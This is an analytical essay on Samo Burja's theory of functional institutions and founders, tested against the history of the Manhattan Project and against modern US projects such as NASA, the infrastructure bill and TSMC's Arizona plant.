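# Samo Burja on the Manhattan Project and whether governments can still run big technology projects

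## Burja's theory of why some organisations work

Samo Burja is a Slovenian writer on institutions who in 2017 founded Bismarck Analysis, a consulting firm that studies political and institutional questions. He has held research fellowships at the Long Now Foundation and the Foresight Institute. His book-length manuscript, *Great Founder Theory*, sets out his general view of history. He has also written and spoken about state megaprojects, which are very large technical projects that a government directs and pays for. The best-known is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Burja asks who starts such projects, who really controls them, and whether today's US government could run one for artificial intelligence. His answers rest on a general theory of why any organisation works.

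Burja calls an organisation that achieves its stated purpose a functional institution. He thinks these are rare and that most other organisations imitate them. In his essay *Functional Institutions are the exception*, he argues that within any type of institution a few organisations outperform the rest by orders of magnitude. In his view, the organisations we see around us work tolerably well because the worst ones have died off, and he gives little credit to people's skill at running them. He also thinks it is much harder to repair a broken institution than to build a working one. If that's right, a government that wants something new done should usually start a new organisation and leave the old one alone.

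In *Why do civilizations collapse?* (2021), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Burja said functional institutions are easy to spot because they produce far more than their peers do with similar resources. They also tend to think for themselves instead of copying other organisations, and their members have deep and quite different skills. He illustrated this last trait with the Prussian General Staff, where a general consulted staff officers who had each planned for particular contingencies. An officer who thought the general had chosen wrongly could object in writing but couldn't overturn the order. Burja's other examples include the Royal Society for roughly its first two centuries, NASA in the 1960s and, with some hesitation, the American defence research agency DARPA.

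### Founders

Burja considers functional institutions the exception. His Great Founder Theory holds that a few individuals shape history by founding them, and that these institutions later decay. Founders contribute "social technology", his term for things like legal codes, organised religions and ways of running an army. He thinks somebody has to invent a social technology and put it into practice, much as somebody has to invent an engine. In a 2020 conversation with the magazine Palladium, he used Napoleon to distinguish his theory from the older Great Man Theory, which focuses on the heroes of grand events. Burja mostly passes over Napoleon's victories and is more interested in the conscription system, the habit of delegating decisions on the battlefield, and the legal code that much of Europe kept after driving the French out.

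Burja argues that a founder can be a small group, citing what happened after Alexander the Great died. Alexander's generals went on to rule Egypt and much of the Near East under a political system quite unlike Macedon's, and local priests and nobles failed to unseat them. Burja told Clearer Thinking that the generals would have fallen if the talent had been Alexander's alone. He also believes that founders are scarce enough that losing one changes what follows. If Charlemagne had died early, for example, the Frankish state would have been different. Burja told Palladium that he is "kind of a determinist" but thinks nobody can predict which society will produce a founder, so an analyst has to take founders as given and study what they do.

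### Bureaucracy as a founder's tool

According to Burja, a founder with good judgment whose project is too big for one person should ideally hand it to a delegate who is competent and shares the founder's goals. Such people are hard to find. If no one suitable is available, the founder should build a bureaucracy, which Burja defines as an automated system of people created to accomplish a goal. A bureaucracy, which he also calls a mech suit made of people, is meant to save a competent person's time. Burja ranks doing the work oneself lower because it limits how ambitious the project can be.

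The definition explains why staff in bureaucracies follow scripts, which is what people most dislike about them. The owner doesn't trust staff to do the right thing without a script, because they may lack the skill or want something else. A rule that stops a clerk from improvising therefore does what the owner wanted. Burja thinks it is a serious mistake to treat a delegate this way. A capable person under a tight script may well conclude that the best way to do the job is to get around the boss, and will probably be good at doing so.

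Burja makes a matching distinction between owned power, which a person holds in their own right, and borrowed power, which someone else lends and can take back. He argues that founders should give delegates owned power and bureaucrats only borrowed power. This is hard to keep up because bureaucrats have years to study the rules that bind them. Burja imagines an assistant whose job is to research a problem, present several options to an absent owner and carry out the one the owner picks. The assistant can make the favoured option attractive and cripple the others. More effectively, the assistant can write the one point that matters into every option and let the owner choose freely on everything else. The owner then loses control even though the assistant has followed the procedure at every step.

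Burja calls a bureaucracy "owned" if somebody can effectively shape it and "abandoned" if nobody can. The owner is usually the bureaucracy's creator, who knows why the procedures are as they are, though a newcomer can become the owner by learning the same things. An abandoned bureaucracy may well have a director, but Burja regards a chief executive who didn't found the company and doesn't understand how its procedures fit together as just another bureaucrat.

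This leads to Burja's claim that abandoned bureaucracies fail. People write procedures for particular circumstances, which later change. Revising the procedures then takes someone who understands their purpose and has the power to change them. The staff lack both that understanding and that power by design, so they keep following the old procedures, which gradually stop achieving anything.

### Succession, and live and dead players

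Founders die or leave, so every functional institution eventually needs a successor with both the founder's skill and the founder's power. Burja calls this the succession problem. In *The Succession Problem* he considers heirs who get only the founder's power or only the founder's skill, and expects trouble in both cases. One reader asked why these cases deserve more attention than other things that can go wrong at a handover. Burja could answer that revising a procedure takes both skill and power, so an heir who lacks either one leaves the bureaucracy abandoned. He believes this has happened across a whole society, whose institutions now run on "in an almost automated fashion".

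Skill is probably the harder of the two to pass on. An organisation can transfer an office by rule, but it can transfer judgment only if it can recognise it. In Clearer Thinking, Burja gives the example of imperial China, where he says almost every dynasty devised a new civil service examination. New exams were needed because candidates had learned, over decades and centuries, to pass the old ones without having the abilities the examiners were looking for, not because the old ones were badly designed.

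This leads to his best-known distinction, between live and dead players. A live player is a person, or a small and closely coordinated group, able to succeed at things it has not done before, while a dead player follows a script. When Palladium asked why he saw so few live players in charge of institutions, Burja pointed to performance, especially how few organisations had adapted quickly to the coronavirus. He compared the typical large organisation to a control room in which every light is green because the lights are broken. Careerists like to report good news, so internal reporting becomes unreliable unless someone at the top pushes the other way.

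### Patrons for unproven science

*Science Needs Sovereigns* (Burja, 2021) applies the argument to research. Most of us can't check most scientific claims, so we go by who vouches for them. Committees and agencies vouch for work with markers they already recognise, such as a long publication list. A new field has no such markers. If a researcher could justify a hypothesis to bureaucrats, Burja writes, the field would already be mature. Professional procedures keep cranks out by reducing variance, which also removes the best outliers. Somebody powerful therefore has to lend a promising scientist their own standing before there are many results, and withdraw it only if the science fails. Charles II did a version of this when he chartered the Royal Society.

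The essay includes a counterexample to its own argument. Joseph Stalin, as powerful a patron as any scientist has had, backed Trofim Lysenko, a biologist who rejected Mendelian genetics. Burja says this set Soviet genetics back by decades and contributed to famines in Ukraine and China. He responds that rulers must award prestige according to real excellence, and that a powerful individual at least has a chance of making the right bet, while a bureaucracy can only pretend to bet.

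The demand that rulers reward real excellence doesn't help much, because a ruler who could reliably spot excellence in an immature field would already have solved the problem the essay is about. The point about chances is better but incomplete. If patronage brings back both the best and the worst outliers, its value depends on how bad the worst ones are. Lysenko did great damage, partly because a Soviet geneticist had no rival patron to turn to. That seems to me an argument for having several patrons rather than an argument for sovereigns.

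### Robert Moses and the Tennessee Valley Authority

Burja's account of bureaucracy gives few real examples, so a reviewer on the discussion forum LessWrong looked for some. The closest fit was Robert Moses, who built many of New York City's bridges, highways and parks. Moses started four public authorities, ran three commissions and chaired the Council of Parks. The reviewer counted these as eight bureaucracies that were both owned and effective by Burja's definitions.

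Moses was not trained as an architect, engineer or city planner, so he may not seem to be the "competent person" whose time a bureaucracy is supposed to save. Another commenter, relying on Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker*, thought this was a small difficulty because Moses could find good specialists when he needed them, and his own skill lay in getting resources through politics and defending them. In Burja's terms, the specialists look like delegates, and the bureaucracy proper was the system that hired and paid workers. The same commenter added that Moses did good work only when it served his interests. This matters for public projects because by "effective" Burja means only that a bureaucracy handles the project its creator built it for, which may not be the project the public wanted.

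The reviewer's other case, the Tennessee Valley Authority, fits the theory much less well. Congress created it in 1933 to develop a poor region through water management and hydroelectric power. Senator George Norris of Nebraska drove the legislation, having earlier blocked Henry Ford's attempt to build a private utility around the federal dam at Muscle Shoals. The reviewer objected that developing a regional economy is something no single person could do, rather than a chore that some competent person wanted to offload. But Burja explicitly includes projects beyond one person's capacity among the reasons to build a bureaucracy, which weakens the objection.

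The authority's long life is harder for Burja's theory to explain. Its creators are dead and the Depression is over, so by his standards it should be abandoned and ineffective. It did drift into fertiliser, farming methods and even vaccination. Yet the valley has its electricity and modern farms, and the authority still generates power after nine decades. Burja allows that some abandoned bureaucracies go on performing vital functions, but he also holds that abandoned bureaucracies quickly become ineffective. The reviewer concluded that the case didn't match the theory, while another reader replied that "abandoned and ineffective" was precisely a match.

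A different critic in the same discussion argued instead that bureaucracies fail because of their size. On this view, a bureaucracy follows its creator's goals while it has about a dozen people, but hardly at all once it is much larger, however recently it was founded. The critic's example was the US Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002 with a clear purpose that, in the critic's view, almost immediately ceased to matter. A defender of Burja replied that a bureaucracy created through political compromise can have several owners with conflicting aims. Both explanations could be partly true, but they imply different outcomes for a huge new organisation with a single strong founder. Burja would expect it to work for as long as the founder stays, while the critic would expect it to slip out of control within a few years at most.

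### What would count against the theory

Readers of *Functional Institutions are the exception* also complained about the shortage of examples. One found the points interesting but "sorely lacking" in cases for or against. Another, who agreed with much of the essay, said it makes many bold claims in quick succession, based on anecdotes and simple models. Burja replied that the essay is a compressed piece from the middle of a longer draft, and that the evidence is in the works it links to. He also defended the style, arguing that academic writers overdo the signs of diligence, which are easy to fake, and that an argument should be judged on its own strength, just as "the best proof is the simplest valid one".

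The comparison with proofs seems wrong. A proof needs no examples because its conclusion follows from premises that the reader already accepts. Burja's claims that most institutions don't work, and that the ones that do have founders behind them, are about how often things happen, so they can only be supported by examining real institutions. He has plenty of cases, and offers them readily in interviews, but he picks them knowing how they turned out.

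The theory's greatest weakness is that it can be made to fit both successes and failures. Burja identifies functional institutions by their success and live players by their performance. If we then find the founder by looking for whoever set up a successful institution, we will always find one, especially since a small group counts. Burja also writes that a bureaucracy with an unskilled owner is as good as abandoned, so when an owned bureaucracy fails, we can always say that the owner lacked skill. He concedes part of this problem for recent history, where, as he told Clearer Thinking, "we don't yet know the score". He said that if he had been speaking in 1970, he might have called Karl Marx a great founder.

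Burja recognises the same problem elsewhere. When a listener at the Palladium event asked whether societies can train great founders, he mentioned Montaigne and John Stuart Mill, whose families and tutors shaped them from childhood for intellectual work, and then remarked that we don't necessarily see the failed attempts. We don't necessarily see the failed founders either, because few historians write about them. Many may have had excellent judgment and full control of organisations that collapsed anyway.

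None of this makes the theory false, and one version of it can be tested. We would have to identify the owner before looking at the results, by asking who understood the procedures and who could change them without permission. We would also need a measure of skill that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as the person's record on earlier projects. Burja's theory would then be weakened by large organisations that kept adapting for decades with no such person in charge, or by repeated failures under owners who had a strong record and the power to change procedures.

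## Who started and who controlled the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is a good case for studying who owned an institution, because historians know who could give the orders at each stage. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis's case study *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, released by Bismarck Analysis in April 2021, follows the physicists who urged governments to build the bomb and then tried, mostly without success, to influence its use. Burja and Lerangis conclude that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people are not enough to affect decisions reliably. Lauro Langosco's review of the study, *Linkpost* (2022), quotes their view that to do so "you must yourself be the decision-maker". Lerangis's Palladium article, *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class*, uses the same research to describe how the project started.

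### A slow start

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A neutron would split an atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which would split further nuclei and release a huge amount of energy in total. He knew of no substance that would do this until the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered, in December 1938, that neutrons split uranium. Szilard feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In August 1939 he wrote a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, urging President Franklin Roosevelt to fund American research, and Roosevelt's friend Alexander Sachs delivered it that autumn.

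Szilard added a note suggesting that the government appoint someone to deal with the physicists. Lerangis thinks Szilard was implicitly proposing himself. Roosevelt's administration instead set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, who had spent forty years in the federal research bureaucracy. Its Army member, Lieutenant Colonel Keith Adamson, told the physicists that it took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. According to TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first*, the physicist Eugene Wigner replied that, if so, the government should cut the armed forces' budget. Adamson offered $6,000 for graphite, and the committee took months to pay it out.

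Work in Britain sped up the programme. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in exile in Britain, estimated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of the rare isotope uranium-235, whereas an earlier published estimate had been in tons. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that their memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD committee, which reported in July 1941. The British now thought they could have a bomb by the end of 1943.

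Lerangis and Ord explain the American response differently. Lerangis emphasises official channels. Vannevar Bush, who by then ran the government's wartime research, dismissed the physicists who asked him to hurry. He commissioned a report from the National Academy of Sciences, then a second report on the first, and ignored an unofficial copy of the British findings. He went to Roosevelt only after the British sent the findings officially, and Roosevelt approved a much larger, secretly funded programme in a single meeting.

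Ord, who relies mainly on Richard Rhodes's histories of the bomb, gives more credit to two men with no authority over the programme. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded to the report. He found that Briggs had filed it away without showing it to the American scientists. Oliphant told Ernest Lawrence, a leading American physicist, and both men pressed the case in Washington.

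These accounts are compatible, since the lobbying may have prepared officials to believe the report while Bush still chose when to act on it. They differ more about the delay. Ord lists Bush, along with Briggs, among the people who held the programme back. Lerangis thinks Bush had good reason to be sceptical, because so many people were asking him to fund supposedly decisive weapons. Roosevelt's approval didn't end the slow period at once. Ord dates the major commitment to September 1942, and finds that the US spent only about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before that and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after.

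### Bush, Conant and Groves

Bush was an engineer who had been vice president of MIT before he moved to Washington to head a research institute. He expected a war and thought that the existing bodies for military research worked badly, so he and some fellow administrators planned a new organisation, the National Defense Research Committee, that would report directly to the president. He won support in Congress and the military, and then from Roosevelt's close adviser Harry Hopkins. Roosevelt approved the committee in 1940 in a meeting of less than ten minutes. Critics complained that a small group had gone around the proper channels to grab money and authority, and Bush agreed in his memoirs that this "is exactly what it was".

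Bush then refused to let anyone bypass his channels. When Lawrence lobbied him about fission, Bush answered that he was in charge, and that Lawrence could follow the committee's procedure or act as an outsider. Lerangis defends him, arguing that a chain of command stops working once people can change policy by bypassing it. Bush also fits Burja's picture of a founder, because he knew what his procedures were for and could change them.

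James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, was Bush's deputy. He ran the research committee after Bush moved up to head its parent body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. Blank argues in *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush* that the two ran the American bomb programme from mid-1940 to mid-1942 and made the later project possible.

Bush eventually brought in General Leslie Groves, who took charge in September 1942. By then the job was mostly industrial. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, and scientific work accounted for only about 8% of the cost. Ord calls Groves "amazingly quick and effective" and considers his appointment a major turning point. That may well be right, but the project also received its top priority rating in September 1942, so it is hard to tell how much of the acceleration was due to Groves.

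None of these three men could decide how the US would use the bomb. Roosevelt kept that decision for himself and named the vice president, the secretary of war, the Army's chief of staff, Bush and Conant to advise him. Bush then told the project's scientists to stay out of policy. Ord reports from Bush's diaries that one of Bush's aims was to silence Lawrence and another physicist, Arthur Compton. In Burja's terms, Bush and Groves had borrowed power, since they could change how the project ran but only the president could change its purpose.

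### Fear of a German bomb

In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Live Players*, a 2024 podcast interview, Burja said the scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, greatly overestimated German nuclear research. He said this overestimate allowed the project to finish before the war ended.

The Americans did overestimate the German threat. Popp, de Klerk and Reed used figures from the Manhattan Project to work out what Germany could have built. They conclude that it could not have built a uranium bomb but might have made a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a coordinated effort by about mid-1940. The Americans had little way of knowing that Germany had not begun one. One reviewer in Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies* points out that they could confidently rule out a German bomb only after they had reached German scientists. Their fear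 also had some basis. According to Ord, the German war office had a secret nuclear project by spring 1939, and in April 1942 German researchers got a reactor to produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did.

Historians mostly support Burja on the motive. Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it difficult to imagine the US government investing so much without credible reports of a German project. A 2015 post on the nuclear history blog Restricted Data, *bad history meets bad journalism*, blames the project's publicists for playing up the race with Germany after Hiroshima. But it accepts that the scientists who lobbied for a bomb between 1939 and about 1944 believed the race was real.

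Fear of Germany can't be the whole explanation, though. Szilard and Einstein were already afraid in 1939, but they got only $6,000 worth of graphite. Large sums followed only after Bush had an official report saying that a bomb was feasible. Fear of Germany also can't explain the last few months, because Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the project continued to its first test in July. Ord points to a strict timetable for finishing while there was still a war to fight. So Burja is probably right that the project would not have finished before the war ended without the German threat, but the threat mattered most in getting the project started, before Los Alamos existed.

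### Szilard and Bohr ask for a say

Szilard spent the war at the project's laboratory in Chicago, which specialised in reactor design. He objected to the restrictions on sharing information between research groups, and even more to scientists having no say in how the government would use their work. He fought with Groves, who put him under surveillance, considered imprisoning him, and didn't change how the project ran. Lerangis traces these fights to the "Bund", a disciplined league of gifted people that Szilard had imagined in the 1920s as a new ruling class. The joint study's conclusion doesn't include this interpretation. It may be true, but Szilard's fear of an arms race would be enough to explain most of what he did.

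Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had far more prestige than Szilard. He believed that nobody could suppress knowledge of fission, so the Allies should tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating joint controls. Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). Churchill opposed telling the Soviets anything. He eventually said Bohr should be detained as a security risk, according to Understanding Society's *The atomic bomb* (2017).

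Roosevelt was much friendlier. According to the case study, he told Bohr that he had read the memorandum, agreed about approaching the Soviets, and expected Churchill to come round. The next month Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and made a short secret agreement to keep the project absolutely secret, go on developing nuclear weapons after the war, and put Bohr under surveillance.

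Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt of his plan and that Churchill then blocked it. The Hyde Park agreement makes this hard to believe. Either Roosevelt had been humouring Bohr or he abandoned the idea within weeks. This is probably the best example for Burja and Lerangis, because Bohr had the advantages an adviser would want, including the president's apparent agreement, and his plan still failed.

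Szilard tried next, writing a memorandum for Roosevelt in March 1945 about the long-term danger of nuclear weapons. In a letter quoted by CERN Courier, Einstein asked the president to see him and wrote, "I have much confidence in Szilard's judgement." Roosevelt died in April. Szilard then got an appointment at the White House through Harry Truman's old associates in Kansas City, but Truman sent him to James Byrnes, who would soon be secretary of state. Szilard asked for a group of scientists to advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes disliked that Szilard wanted to take part in policymaking and, according to the Nuclear Museum, refused to pass the memorandum on.

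In May Szilard went to Washington, where the Interim Committee was considering how to use the bomb. He tried to win over J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos and one of four scientists on the committee's advisory panel, but Oppenheimer disagreed. The committee later asked the panel to find a harmless demonstration that might make Japan surrender. The panel reluctantly concluded that none would work, and it recommended using the bomb on Japanese cities.

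Szilard's last attempt was a July petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Ord counts 70 signatures, including Szilard's. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Manhattan Project* reports 155 from the Chicago laboratory alone, and a counter-petition launched by some scientists there. Groves insisted that the petition go through the chain of command, and it probably never reached Truman.

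The government took advice from a panel of scientists about using the bomb. Szilard lost partly because the scientists with the best access disagreed with him. His lack of office may not fully explain his failure, since the panel might have made the same recommendation even if he had held office.

### Does influence require being the decision-maker?

Langosco accepts a weak version of the thesis, that people who want influence need to understand the institution they work in well. He is sympathetic to the strong version, that they must make the decisions themselves, but isn't convinced.

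The weak version has good support. Szilard had assumed that the government would readily take an interest once experiments showed that fission releases neutrons, as physicists would. Bush knew whom to see and in what order. Lerangis himself gives three reasons for Bush's success, and only one of them, that he was better placed, has to do with office. The other two are that he understood the state better and had better-organised people behind him.

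Bush's career counts against the strong version at the point where it matters most. Before 1940 he had no authority over weapons research. He got it by persuading Hopkins and Roosevelt, using his prestige, expertise, access and a good argument. Frisch and Peierls had even less standing, but their memorandum started the chain of events that led to the American decision of 1941.

A commenter on Langosco's review thought Bohr and Szilard failed because the task was very hard. Officials regarded them as experts on making the bomb and had no reason to defer to them on using it. The commenter also thought chance played a part, and quoted Szilard's recollection that he heard of Roosevelt's death within minutes of being encouraged to send the president his memorandum. The commenter wrote that Szilard might have succeeded if Roosevelt had died some days later. This seems unlikely, since Bohr did meet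 Roosevelt and still failed.

A better objection is that international control of nuclear weapons was hard to achieve. Langosco agreed and cited Zaidi and Dafoe, who judge that better policymaking would probably not have achieved it in 1945–46. They call the failure "overdetermined", because the US and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world and already distrusted each other. American officials did listen to experts on this question. In early 1946 a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer designed an international authority that would own all the raw materials for nuclear weapons and run all the dangerous work. The US proposed a heavily changed version of their plan to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. So the scientists' failure to secure international control is poor evidence that governments ignore scientists. Bohr's earlier proposal is a separate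 case, because he made it while the US, Britain and the Soviet Union were still allies. Ord thinks trying it would have risked little, since Soviet spies already had access to the secrets.

The scientists also had some successes. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish results showing that graphite worked well in a reactor, and persuaded Louis Turner to hold back a paper on what we now call plutonium. German researchers had measured graphite wrongly and came to depend on heavy water from a single vulnerable plant in Norway. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably contributed to this, though the Germans also overlooked a correct Soviet measurement in a prominent journal. Szilard didn't need any authority over Fermi and Turner, because they could decide for themselves whether to publish. After the war he campaigned against military control of atomic energy, and Lerangis gives him some of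 the credit for the 1946 law that put civilians in charge. Von Hippel (2024) also holds that some scientists successfully influenced nuclear policy.

Burja and Lerangis could reply that they mean reliable influence, which a few successes don't establish. Oppenheimer's later career supports them. Von Hippel recounts that Oppenheimer was the government's leading technical adviser on nuclear weapons for five years after the war, and that his advisory career ended in 1954, after he had recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. But a claim about reliability requires comparing advisers with people in office, and Bush is the obvious person to compare with Bohr.

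In September 1944, the month of the Hyde Park agreement, Bush and Conant gave the secretary of war advice much like Bohr's. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the two men warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union, and recommended sharing scientific information. Bush sat on the president's advisory group, but Roosevelt had just agreed to the opposite policy. In November 1945 Bush tried again, proposing international control in stages. Byrnes, who had turned Szilard away that spring, adopted a modified version of the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe say he changed his mind because he found the bomb wasn't helping him negotiate with the Soviets. This fits another of the commenter's suggestions, that experts get their way when their conclusions happen to suit the government, as with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that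 phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer.

Whether Bush's case supports the thesis therefore depends on who counts as a decision-maker. If Bush counts, his position gave him control over building the bomb but not over nuclear policy, where he had to persuade people just as Bohr did. If only the president counts, the thesis is easier to defend but gives almost nobody usable advice. Even a president couldn't have achieved international control without Stalin's consent.

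## Why Burja doubts that today's US government could repeat it

Burja thinks the US government has lost abilities it had in the 1940s. In a 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, the host raised the subject of secret AI research, and Burja replied that the wartime government could probably do such things well but "we are not dealing with a World War II era government". He didn't fully explain the decline, but he made three complaints that don't depend on each other, about classified research, the politics of federal spending and how hard it has become to build anything.

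### Secrecy

Burja expects that if the government classified a technology project now, it would produce "waste shielded from oversight" and no breakthrough. He also thinks secrecy slows science. He would keep a few things secret, such as how the National Security Agency applies AI to its own work. Otherwise he would declassify as much technology as possible and give it to American companies, even if China caught up with Silicon Valley three or four years later. He thinks America's true advantages are its wealth and the speed of its science.

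Burja mentions In-Q-Tel, the investment fund that the CIA helped set up in 1999, as a precedent. This is an odd choice, because In-Q-Tel mostly moves technology in the other direction, by investing in private companies whose products the intelligence agencies might want to use. Still, a secretive part of government did decide to rely on the commercial sector, which is close to what Burja wants.

The wartime project, supposedly the good case, also had very little oversight. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) quotes Vannevar Bush telling Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the work. Roosevelt paid for the early research from discretionary funds. Officials scolded members of Congress who asked where the money was going, including Harry Truman, then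 a senator. Eventually they told a few politicians about the project so they could approve further spending and keep their colleagues quiet. Bush had guessed that the expanded project would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion.

A fivefold overrun can be justified. Bush was guessing the cost of factories of a kind nobody had built, and about 80% of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that produced the uranium and plutonium. The project also tried several ways of making bomb material at once, because nobody knew which would work. But Congress couldn't tell whether the overrun was justified. If the bomb had failed, the same arrangements would have hidden a $2 billion failure, at least until the end of the war.

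So if anything protected the wartime project from waste, it was the competence of Bush and Groves and the pressure of the war, not secrecy. Burja's complaint about classified projects therefore depends on the people who would run them having got worse, and he gave no evidence of that in the interview. He also has to account for the F-117 stealth aircraft, which Lockheed developed in secret for the Air Force and first flew in 1981, seven years before the government admitted that it existed. If the government has lost the ability to run secret projects, it seems to have lost it fairly recently.

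Burja has better support for his claim that secrecy achieves little. Wellerstein points out that the wartime restrictions kept Congress and the American public uninformed but didn't keep out Soviet spies. Germany and Japan didn't find out about the project, but that was largely because they had hardly any working intelligence network in the US.

Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, is a current example of the oversight problem. The blog Behind the Black reports that the Congressional Budget Office put its cost at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, more than six times what the head of the programme had predicted. The budget office had to make its estimate without detailed data from the administration. The two figures may describe rather different systems, but outsiders can't easily check that without the data.

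### Work in all fifty states

The Manhattan Project didn't have to win votes in Congress because it was kept secret from Congress. An open project has to win them every year, and Burja thinks this has damaged NASA. He says the agency must do something in all 50 states to protect its budget, because a state that gets nothing will turn against it. He considers this a bad way to build rockets. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, doesn't need a facility in every state.

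Burja seems to have said little about Apollo, though he counts NASA in the 1960s among his functional institutions. Apollo is the obvious test of whether spreading work across the country is enough to ruin a space programme. If it were, Apollo should have either failed or kept its contracts in a few places. In *The Political Machine Behind the Apollo Program* (2020), a Palladium review of a history of the programme, Ryan Khurana writes that Apollo used 20,000 contracting companies from all 50 states, with more than 400,000 people. The manufacturer North American Rockwell alone passed more than $1 billion to subcontractors and suppliers around the country for the Apollo spacecraft, according to NASA's *CSM Subcontractors*.

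Politics had a part in this from the start. Before Kennedy announced the goal of a moon landing, James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the 1960s, told Vice President Lyndon Johnson that it would need political support for the whole decade. W. Henry Lambright writes in *Managing America to the Moon* that before the end of 1961 NASA, under Webb, had given the three rocket stages to three different companies and the guidance system to MIT, and had chosen the Houston area for a new centre for crewed spaceflight. Houston was the home of Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of NASA's budget. Lambright thinks all these decisions had good technical grounds and also built a coalition of support in Congress. Webb needed that support in 1963, when Kennedy suggested cooperating with the Soviet Union in space and NASA's critics tried to cut its budget. Thomas helped him defeat the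 attempt, though NASA got a much smaller increase than it had asked for.

Webb allowed for this kind of setback. According to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, he raised the early cost estimates as far as he could, so that NASA could still finish if Congress gave it less than it requested. He once projected that NASA would need more than $35 billion through 1970. Lambright puts the cost of Apollo at $24 billion. Unlike Bush, who got the money for a big project by hiding it from Congress, Webb gave Congress reasons to want the project and asked for plenty of money.

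NASA's spending since then has reached every state, but very unevenly. NASA's historical data book records contracts in every state between 1979 and 1988, with California getting the most. In fiscal 1987, five states received 70% of the agency's prime contract money, according to an article in *Space Power Volume 11 Number 1 1992*, though subcontracts may well have spread it further. In 2015, California received $3.8 billion in contracts and other awards and Mississippi about $29 million, according to The Space Report's *NASA Contract and Assistance Awards by State*. NASA does seem to care about having something to show each state, since it publishes its economic impact state by state (NASA, 2023). But much of the money goes where the large centres and contractors are.

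Burja is therefore right about what NASA does, but he is probably wrong that it explains the decline, because NASA did the same thing when it was at its best. A better explanation is that Apollo had a goal and a deadline, and Webb had a president who backed him. Kennedy sided with Webb when the president's science adviser challenged NASA's chosen route to the moon, and again when Webb's own head of crewed spaceflight went to the press to demand more money. After the landings the goal was gone, but the centres, the contracts and the members of Congress who defended them remained. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, told James Pethokoukis that human spaceflight got off track by trying to relive Apollo and to fulfil the "institutions and congressional mandates" created for it.

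This fits Burja's view of bureaucracies that outlive their purpose, and recent evidence from NASA supports it. The agency lost a fifth of its workforce in 2025, but its large moon rocket and crew capsule, SLS and Orion, continued unchanged with funding locked in through 2032, according to Planetary Radio (2026). Fear of failure may also matter. John Logsdon, a space policy historian, told Inside Science that NASA couldn't take the risks today that it took during Apollo.

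The contrast between SpaceX and the government is less simple than Burja makes it sound, as he partly admits when he calls the government SpaceX's biggest client. According to a Brookings podcast (2025), SpaceX had $3.8 billion in federal contracts in 2024 and is NASA's largest private contractor. When it entered the market, SpaceX complained that Boeing and Lockheed held a monopoly, and it sued the Air Force to get in. By the end of the Biden administration, SpaceX effectively had a monopoly itself, and for a time the Defense Department had no other way to launch its most important missions. So the US government can still get excellent rockets, but it does so by paying a company that a founder controls. In Burja's terms, it has given that founder owned power, which it can't easily take back.

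### Bridges and chip plants

Burja also doubts that the country can build physical infrastructure. In 2024 he asked whether anyone could point to a single bridge built with the trillion dollars of the infrastructure bill. There was one in Pittsburgh, where the Fern Hollow Bridge collapsed in January 2022 and a replacement paid for with money from the law opened that December. Burja talks as though the whole trillion went on bridges. The law, which Congress passed in November 2021, came to about $1.2 trillion, but it set aside only around $40 billion specifically for bridges. The rest was for roads, railways, water pipes, broadband and much else, over several years.

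Burja's argument is stronger for large projects. The Fern Hollow bridge is short, and Pennsylvania used emergency powers to replace it quickly. The federal government awarded about $1.6 billion around the end of 2022 for the Brent Spence corridor, which carries two interstate highways between Ohio and Kentucky, but the main construction hadn't begun when Burja gave his interview.

His other example is the Arizona plant of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Burja said much of the delay there came from things unrelated to making chips, such as complying with building codes. TSMC announced the plant in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed this to 2025, citing a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment. Its chief executive has since complained about permits too, so Burja seems to have named one of at least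 two causes. The plant started volume production in late 2024, a few months after the interview and roughly on the original schedule.

Burja also got the price wrong when he said the US had spent $100 billion and got an Arizona chip plant. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies for the whole industry, and TSMC's share was up to $6.6 billion. Burja's point about running costs is stronger. He cites TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, as saying that chips cost 50% more to make in America. Waiving the building codes would get a plant open sooner but wouldn't reduce that extra cost much.

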